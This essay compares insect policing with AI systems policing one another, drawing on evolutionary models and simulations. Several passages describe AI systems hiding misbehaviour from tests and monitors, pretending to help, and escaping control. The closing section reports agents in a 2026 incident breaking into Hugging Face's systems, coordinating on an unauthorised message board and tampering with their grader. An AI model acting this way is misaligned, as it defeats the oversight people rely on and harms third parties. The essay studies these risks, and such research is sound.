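Hendrycks wants a coalition of AIs with different goals, and he finds it plausible that this would be less risky than one powerful AI. But enforcers with different origins may also compete with one another, which gives them a reason to police selfishly. Similarly, when insect workers are less closely related, they gain more from removing each other's eggs but also from laying their own. A varied group of AI enforcers would therefore be safest if each gained by exposing the others' misconduct but not by taking their place.

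### Signals that can be forged

Honeybee workers police by recognising chemical signals, and some parasitic workers escape by imitating a queen. An AI enforcer would also have to rely on signals, such as a system's behaviour in tests, its records and its statements about its plans. A harmful system might be able to fake all of these.

Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, in which software reduced a car's emissions during a test and let them rise again on the road. An AI that recognised when it was being tested could also change its behaviour for the test, and imperfect tests would make such systems more common even if nobody had designed them to cheat.

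Suppose 1,000 systems are harmful and 10 of them hide it during tests. Each round of testing removes 90% of those that don't hide it but only 10% of those that do.

| Rounds of testing | Harmful systems that don't hide it | Harmful systems that hide it | Share that hide it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| 1 | 99 | 9 | 8% |
| 2 | 9.9 | 8.1 | 45% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 88% |

Testing has removed more than 99% of the harmful systems, but if the survivors multiply, most of the new harmful systems will be ones the test rarely catches. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* compares this problem to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics.

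Training can have the same effect as removing systems. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, who penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to conceal the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Requiring AIs to be honest might not be enough either. Hendrycks points out that an AI that believed a dangerous plan was safe could report its beliefs truthfully and still mislead people.

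Some biological signals are hard to forge. A common wasp worker who copied egg marks, for example, would probably reveal her own fertility. AI designers could look for signals that are similarly hard to separate from the behaviour they indicate.

AI enforcers can also look inside the systems they police, which no insect can do. Hendrycks suggests examining the internal workings of neural networks and using other networks to automate the search for harmful plans. Chassang adds that designers can choose how visible an AI's preferences are to other AIs. But looking inside a system helps only if the enforcer can interpret what it sees, and Hendrycks warns that neural networks may remain too complex for people to understand. If only AI enforcers can interpret them, people will have to trust the enforcers' reports.

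### The objection that AI is designed

Many people would object that theories about natural selection don't apply to AI systems, because developers design, train and retrain them. *The Selfish Machine* makes a more careful version of this objection. It accepts that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection but compares the process to domestication, because intelligent people who can plan ahead choose which systems to keep and may well prefer docile and obedient ones. In that case, even ruthless market competition would not necessarily favour selfishness.

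In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry applies this argument to current methods. He accepts that developers use repeated variation and selection to improve AI systems, but notes that people set the benchmarks and control reproduction at every stage. Müller and colleagues write in their reply that he agrees uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thinks they have overstated how close it is.

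The usual answer is that selection requires only that systems differ, that later systems resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread more than others. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, which engineers designed. Chrome spread because its features attracted users, Internet Explorer disappeared, and Microsoft based its next browser on the same technology as Chrome. Design may even speed up evolution. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in its account of *Evolvable AI*, notes that AI systems could inherit traits acquired during use and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations.

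This answer shows that AI systems can evolve, but not that they will become selfish. Whether they do depends on why people or other AIs copy one system rather than another. In the experiment with red and green bacteria, the researchers preserved a mixture that would otherwise have disappeared. If people control the copying of AI enforcers as firmly, they can in principle favour the ones that serve people, even when serving people uses resources.

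However, the researchers could directly measure the colour of each community, whereas developers who want loyal enforcers can measure only how the enforcers behave in tests. Müller and colleagues argue in their reply to Boudry that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong because behavioural tests are poor at finding rare but catastrophic failures. For example, an enforcer that failed disastrously once in every 100,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of completing a 10,000-task test without a failure. They add that developers may have to give up some usefulness to get more controllability, or vice versa.

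Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues mostly about how firm human control is and how long it will last. Müller and colleagues argue that with so much at stake, regulators should act before the danger is obvious. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it. Without them, regulators would have difficulty telling when a population of AI systems had begun to escape human control.

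The HUN-REN Centre reports that Müller and colleagues want humans to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. AI enforcers could weaken that control. People would use them mainly because they couldn't watch every system themselves, and an enforcer that decides which systems keep running also influences which ones get copied. As people leave more of these decisions to enforcers, the comparison with domestication becomes weaker, and what the enforcers themselves stand to gain matters more.

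## Simulations and observations of AI agents policing one another

Chassang asks how a population of AI agents might stay useful to humans after humans have lost control of it. Humans write the agents' first instructions, but the agents then decide what to produce, whom to trade with and how much to give away. Humans are outside the reproducing group, so an agent that gives them something has less left for its own growth. Sharing with humans can last only if the agents police one another.

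### A farming game for AI agents

In Chassang's game, half of the agents run barley farms and half run hops farms. Each round has three steps:

1. Each agent plants a seed and harvests its crop.
2. The game pairs barley farms with hops farms at random. If both partners agree to trade, each gets beer. If either refuses, neither gets any.
3. Each agent decides how much of its beer to send to humans and invests the rest in expansion.

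Some farms then close, and new ones replace them. The more beer an agent has invested, the better its chance of winning a new farm, which follows the same rules as the old one. If two agents trade equally often, one that keeps all its beer expands twice as fast as one that sends half to humans.

Each agent follows a constitution, a short list of principles in ordinary language. Agents can read a partner's constitution before deciding whether to trade, and refusing to trade is the only sanction. Refusal also harms the agent that refuses, because both partners go without beer for that round. It doesn't deter anyone, because agents follow the rules they already have. Refusal works only if excluded farms expand less, so that their rules become rarer.

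### Why adding more rules doesn't help

Chassang first considers a very large population in which new types of agent are rare. If everyone is an altruist, who shares with humans and trades with anyone, a selfish agent can trade with all of them and keep everything, so selfishness spreads.

Now suppose every agent is an enforcer, meaning it shares with humans and trades only with agents that also share. A lone selfish agent gets no beer. But the second-order free-rider problem arises again, because an altruist that doesn't enforce can trade with all the enforcers and expand as fast as they do, so selection doesn't remove it. If such altruists become common by chance, selfish agents can trade with them and spread.

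Enforcers could add a rule to trade only with other enforcers. That would expose the altruists, but an agent could then drop the new rule without losing any trade. However many such rules the agents add, nobody checks whether they follow the last one. Chassang proves that no finite number of such rules can make sharing with humans stable, whereas a population of purely selfish agents is stable.

The solution is a "norm enforcer" that refuses to trade with anyone whose rules are weaker than its own, including anyone who lacks this refusal rule. A mutant that drops any of the rules can therefore trade only with other mutants.

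Let s be the share of beer that norm enforcers send to humans, and let u be the fraction of agents that are selfish. A selfish agent meets another selfish agent with probability u and then invests all its beer. A norm enforcer meets another norm enforcer with probability 1 − u and invests a fraction 1 − s. Their average investments are therefore u and (1 − s)(1 − u). With s = 0.5, this gives:

| Selfish agents in the population (u) | Investment by a selfish agent | Investment by a norm enforcer |
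| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Norm enforcers expand faster than selfish agents as long as selfish agents make up less than (1 − s)/(2 − s) of the population, where s is the share of beer that goes to humans. When half of the beer goes to humans, this threshold is one third, and above it selfish agents expand faster. Between one third and one half of the population, selfish agents complete fewer trades than norm enforcers but make up for it by keeping all their beer.

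### Why norm enforcers lose in the long run

In a small population, selfish agents can reach one third by luck, and selection then favours them. Chassang models this with N farms, replacing one at a time. Rare mutations turn norm enforcers into selfish agents and selfish agents into norm enforcers equally often. The chance that the descendants of a single mutant take over the whole population is

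- 1/(2 − s)^(N − 1) for a selfish agent among norm enforcers
- [(1 − s)/(2 − s)]^(N − 1) for a norm enforcer among selfish agents.

With s = 0.5 and N = 10, the probability of a selfish takeover is (2/3)^9, or 2.6%, and the probability of the reverse is (1/3)^9, or 0.005%. A selfish takeover is therefore 512 times as likely, so in the long run the population consists of norm enforcers only 1/513 of the time, or about 0.2%.

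The long-run share is even smaller in larger populations, but they take much longer to reach it. Among 100 farms, the chance that one selfish mutant takes over is (2/3)^99, or about 4 in a billion billion. A large population of norm enforcers could therefore last almost indefinitely if mutations came one at a time, but it is at risk when mutations are frequent enough for many selfish farms to appear together.

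Chassang also thinks it is optimistic to assume equal mutation rates, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it.

### Enforcers that wait for a majority

Norm enforcers do worst when they are rare, because they refuse most trades and still give away half of what they produce. Chassang therefore proposes "pragmatic" norm enforcers, whose behaviour depends on how common they are:

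- At first, they trade with everyone and send nothing to humans, just as selfish agents do.
- Once they reach a threshold of at least half of the population, they trade only with one another, but still send nothing to humans.
- Above a second threshold, they begin to share with humans, and they increase the amount until it reaches s at a third threshold.

For half of the beer to eventually go to humans, the second threshold must be at least two thirds. Pragmatic enforcers then never expand more slowly than selfish agents. Chassang proves that, if mutations are rare, the population consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half of the time. The true figure can be much higher. With the thresholds from one of Chassang's numerical examples (50%, 85% and 95%) and s = 0.5, the formula for ten farms gives about 99%, compared with 0.2% for ordinary norm enforcers.

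The drawback of this stability is that humans receive nothing until the enforcers are a large majority. With these thresholds, a population of 80% pragmatic enforcers would send humans no beer. Between the first two thresholds, the enforcers practise selfish policing, since they exclude selfish agents while keeping everything for themselves. They differ from other selfish police only in having a rule to start sharing later. An agent that had dropped this rule would behave the same way until the second threshold, so the others could detect it only by reading its constitution.

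### Playing the game with language models

Chassang then had a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, make the agents' decisions. Chassang ran the simulation ten times for each of four constitutions. Each run started with 100 farms that all had the same constitution and lasted 100 rounds.

All four constitutions included an instruction to avoid rotten seeds. The altruists' constitution also included an instruction to return at least half of their beer to humans. Enforcers had the same rules as altruists and also refused partners who didn't commit to returning at least 40%. Norm enforcers also refused partners who weren't selective about their own partners.

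The pragmatic constitution was more generous than the theoretical version. It told agents to return at least half of their beer if their partner was committed to sharing, and 30% otherwise. Agents also learned what share of beer had gone to humans in the previous round. They applied all their restrictions on trade if that share was above 40%, but required only that a partner return something if it was below.

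The language model revised each farm's constitution after every round, based on that farm's results. The constitution was also the farm's only memory, so notes about which seeds grew best took up space that could have gone to commitments to humans.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Total beer produced | Trades completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
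| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Farms that started as enforcers sent humans about 44% more beer than farms that started as altruists. Norm enforcers sent a larger share of their beer than ordinary enforcers did, but they refused so many trades that there was less beer to share, and humans received about the same amount. Pragmatic enforcers sent about 27% more than ordinary enforcers, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

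None of the constitutions prevented decline. In the last 20 rounds, humans received only about 6% of the beer under each of the first three, and their share also fell over time under the pragmatic one. If the altruists had kept to their original rule, humans would have received about 8,500 units, nearly twice what the pragmatic enforcers sent. Commitments to humans usually weakened, became more conditional, or were replaced by advice about growth, rather than disappearing all at once.

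At the end of the runs, humans were getting little beer, but agents were still refusing many trades. Chassang infers that the habit of refusing outlasts the habit of sharing. If so, AI enforcers could keep excluding others after losing the purpose people gave them, much as workers in one queenless honeybee colony kept eating eggs.

### How far to trust the simulation

Chassang sped up evolution to save money, so the simulation cannot show how quickly real agents would drift. In each round, 40 of the 100 farms closed, and every farm had a 25% chance of having one of its ten possible principles rewritten from scratch. A given principle therefore had a 2.5% chance of replacement per round, or about 92% over 100 rounds, before counting routine revisions. It's not surprising that few commitments survived. The differences between constitutions are more informative, since the same pressure applied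 to all four.

The ranking was similar when other language models made the decisions. In ten runs per constitution with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the share sent to humans was 16.9% for altruists and 34.4% for pragmatic enforcers. The pragmatic constitution also did best in single runs with gpt-5-mini, although in one version of the simulation, norm enforcers sent less beer to humans than ordinary enforcers did.

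It's less clear why the pragmatic constitution did best. Chassang thinks the pragmatic agents refused trades at better times, because they completed about as many trades as norm enforcers but sent more beer to humans. But they also had a second rule about how much to share and received information about the whole population that the others lacked. The simulation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

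The agents in each run also used the same language model, so the simulation could not show whether an AI enforcer would favour systems built on its own model over others. Such favouritism could matter a great deal in practice, because it would bias the operator's record of misconduct.

Chassang considers the visibility of constitutions one of the strongest assumptions. A company can publish the principles it gives its AI, but outsiders may not be able to tell whether the AI applies them to every important decision. Chassang is also inconsistent about how much partners could see in the simulation. In the main text, partners in the gpt-6-luna runs read each other's constitutions, but an appendix describes a summary of the relevant rules. Agents could instead judge partners by their past choices, but these might also be hard to observe.

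Refusing to trade also works only if agents need one another. If one AI system could produce everything itself, the others could not police it by excluding it from trade.

### When machines are not fully transparent

The visibility assumption may be even more important than Chassang suggests. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and new machines. Each new machine runs a copy of its maker's software. People cannot change the software, but they control the electricity and buy and sell the machines. In the efficient version of this economy, each machine makes one replacement for itself and uses the rest of its output for consumer goods.

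Suppose a copying error produces a machine that makes slightly more than one copy of itself. If buyers understand exactly what every machine does, the faulty machine's copies can have a low market price. Firms then earn little by running it, so they give it less electricity and it doesn't spread. If buyers can't tell machines apart, the faulty one gets as much electricity as the others and multiplies faster than they do. A machine that made 1.01 copies in each generation would multiply about 21,000-fold in 1,000 generations if nothing slowed it down.

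Between these extremes, buyers might see a fairly accurate but imperfect signal of how many copies a machine makes. Ely and Szentes found that even the slightest imperfection makes the efficient economy unstable. In the only stable outcome, machines make nothing but machines and people have nothing to consume.

This happens because small deviations are hard to see. As a deviation gets smaller, its reproductive advantage shrinks, but the market's ability to penalise it shrinks much faster, so some deviation is always small enough to escape.

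The result describes where the economy ends up, which may take a very long time to reach if each deviation has only a tiny advantage. It also assumes that deviations can be of any size. If faulty machines always differed noticeably from efficient ones, accurate monitoring might be enough to stop them. People in the model can respond only through prices and electricity, whereas real operators could inspect a suspicious machine or replace its software.

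Even so, the result is a reason for caution about any scheme that relies on AI enforcers to detect misconduct. Norm enforcers stop every weakening of the rules because they can see each one. If they noticed only large violations, small ones might accumulate.

### When humans reward the AI systems that serve them

Lo and Zhao give humans a more active role. Their model has competing lineages of AI systems, each made up of many copies that share software and infrastructure. A copy can either use all its resources to reproduce or use a fraction c of them to help humans. In each AI generation, a failure affects every copy at once with probability p, after which the copies need restoring.

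A lineage of AI copies that sometimes help humans grows more slowly in normal times, but it recovers better after a failure if humans prefer to restore copies that have helped them. Natural selection can therefore favour some help for humans even though no AI system intends it.

This works only if humans can tell which copies have helped. Let a be the accuracy of human judgement, so that humans restore a copy that has helped with probability a and one that hasn't with probability 1 − a. If the AI systems cannot restore themselves, the share of copies that selection favours helping is

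p/c − (1 − p)(1 − a)/(2a − 1),

or zero if this is negative. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, it gives:

| Accuracy of human judgement (a) | Share of copies that help humans |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 20% |
| 95% | 15% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 85% | None |

When accuracy is below about 85.5%, too much of the restoration goes to copies that did nothing. Even perfect judgement produces only 20% in this example, because failures are rare compared with the resources helping uses up. Lo and Zhao add that this may be too little for humans to survive if harmful, self-serving AI systems become very numerous.

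The incentive to help humans also disappears if AI systems learn to restore themselves. In the same example, once they can do this about a fifth as well as humans, selection favours giving humans no help, however accurate their judgement. An AI enforcer that could repair and redeploy systems without human help might therefore weaken the dependence on humans that kept it useful.

If humans also reward helpful copies in normal times with extra resources, such as data or hardware, and those rewards make up for what the copies use up by helping, selection favours helping all the time. With c = 0.1 and judgement that is 90% accurate, the reward would have to be at least 12.5% of a copy's normal output. In the models of corruption, enforcers likewise did better with an honest source of income.

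Humans then face their own free-rider problem. Judging AI systems takes effort, and people who make no effort may share the benefits. If everyone benefits equally, selection in the model eliminates the people who do the judging, and help from AI systems disappears too. People who judge carefully can persist if they keep enough of the benefit for themselves and enough others already judge carefully. Lo and Zhao treat careful judging as an inherited human trait, which is less realistic than modelling a government or company that pays people to do it.

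### Why harsher penalties can backfire

Lo and Zhao also consider direct control, in which humans limit the reproduction of systems they judge to be self-serving. Some systems respond by helping humans, while others pretend to help or find ways to reproduce outside human control. In one example:

- Helping uses 10% of a system's resources, pretending uses 15% and escaping control uses 20%.
- Humans misjudge 10% of the systems that help and 10% of those that are openly self-serving.
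- Systems that pretend or escape avoid the penalty altogether.

Genuine help is the most successful strategy only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's offspring. With a weaker penalty, open selfishness is more successful. A harsher penalty does too much damage to helpful systems that humans have misjudged, so pretending to help becomes more successful. If humans misjudged fewer systems, they could safely use harsher penalties.

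Penalties may also have no lasting effect. Suppose humans give up control and their later rewards don't favour systems that help. If helping uses 5% of a lineage's resources, then after 50 AI generations the size of a lineage that always helps, relative to one that never does, will have fallen to about 8% of what it was. Lo and Zhao put 50 AI generations within a single human generation.

Lo and Zhao don't model AI enforcers, and they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. But an operator who used AI enforcers to judge other systems would have to worry about the enforcers' error rate for the same reason, in addition to any misconduct by the enforcers.

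### Whether punishment changes how language models behave

Chassang's agents never learn from being refused, whereas people often cooperate more when others can punish them. Several experiments have tested whether language models also cooperate more when they can be punished, using public goods games like those in the models of bribery.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents saw what the others had contributed and could then pay to punish them. Allowing punishment didn't increase cooperation at any model size tested. Agents also showed almost no sign of retaliating. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12.

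These agents may have refrained from revenge simply because they pay little attention to punishment, not because they have a restraint that would be desirable in enforcers. That could also explain why punishment didn't increase cooperation. Punishment may also have failed because it was poorly targeted. One 32-billion-parameter model did tend to punish low contributors, but the evidence didn't establish whether larger models generally target punishment better.

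In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose each round between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. Members of the first group received extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing one another, so an agent could become a second-order free rider by keeping its tokens. According to the paper's title, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, "become free-riders" in these games. Greater reasoning ability may therefore not make an AI system more willing to enforce rules, especially if the system realises that others could do it.

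These experiments are evidence against relying on punishment to make language models behave better, but not against exclusion. In Chassang's game, refusing to trade with an agent limits how far its rules spread, so refusal can work even if the agent never changes its behaviour. The games were also short and artificial, and none of the agents was specifically assigned to enforce rules.

### Agents that objected during the Hugging Face incident

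In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents coordinating the attack over several days through a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says about 1,200 agents used the board, although each was supposed to be working separately.

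According to Lo and Zhao, about 700 of the agents took part in the attack, and much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that was grading them. The incident shows how some agents reacted when others broke the rules, but it was not a test of AI enforcers, because OpenAI was testing the agents' abilities and had not asked them to police one another.

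A few agents objected. Chassang quotes one that saw others gaining access to Hugging Face's systems, called it "clearly unethical" and decided not to join in. A reader's comment on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong quotes an agent that judged another's conduct malicious and refused to take part at all.

These agents behaved better than the rest, but refusing to join in is not policing. Neither quotation shows an agent trying to stop the others or alert a person. In Chassang's game, refusal works as a sanction because every agent needs a trading partner. With hundreds of willing participants, the attack could presumably have gone ahead without the few who refused.

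About 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't take part in the attack, but they didn't necessarily all object to it, since some may never have had a reason or an opportunity to join. The evidence also comes from an investigation on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions except where they note it, but a commenter on LessWrong criticised the company for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

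Another agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task but carried on. Chassang quotes its reasoning that the task was impossible and "peers doing it". This complicates Chassang's proposal, because pragmatic enforcers also relax their standards when too few others uphold them. Their rules specify when to relax and when to become strict again, whereas this agent seems to have treated other agents' misconduct as permission. An agent trained to be pragmatic might have trouble distinguishing between following such rules and simply copying misconduct.

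### Ideas that spread without reproduction

Misconduct also spread differently in the incident than in Chassang's game, where a selfish rule becomes common because farms that follow it win more farms. As far as the official reports show, agents in the incident shared ideas through the message board instead of copying themselves.

One of those ideas came from the agent that started the board, which misunderstood how OpenAI was grading the task and shared its interpretation along with its findings. A later agent with the same task read both and accepted the mistaken interpretation. It then decided to delegate work instead of doing everything itself, and went on to direct hundreds of agents.

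Chassang compares this to bacteria, which inherit genes from their parents but can also pick up small rings of DNA, called plasmids, from other bacteria, including other species. Plasmids help spread antibiotic resistance. Similarly, an agent could pick up a harmful idea from an unrelated agent by reading a message or file.

This limits what AI enforcers could achieve by shutting agents down. When honeybee workers eat an egg, they also destroy the genes in it, but shutting down the agent that started the message board would have left its messages for others to read. Chassang therefore recommends that people track down the files and messages a harmful agent has produced and keep other agents away from them.

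Because ideas spread between agents, AI enforcers could also be drawn into misconduct in a way that biological police mostly can't. A honeybee worker cannot acquire the genes of a worker whose eggs she destroys, but an AI enforcer would have to read the messages of the agents it was investigating, and some of those messages might persuade it. Chassang suggests training agents to recognise misconduct, preserve the evidence and explain it clearly to humans or other agents. In the incident, the agents that objected would then have been expected to preserve evidence of the attack and report it, as well as stay out of it.
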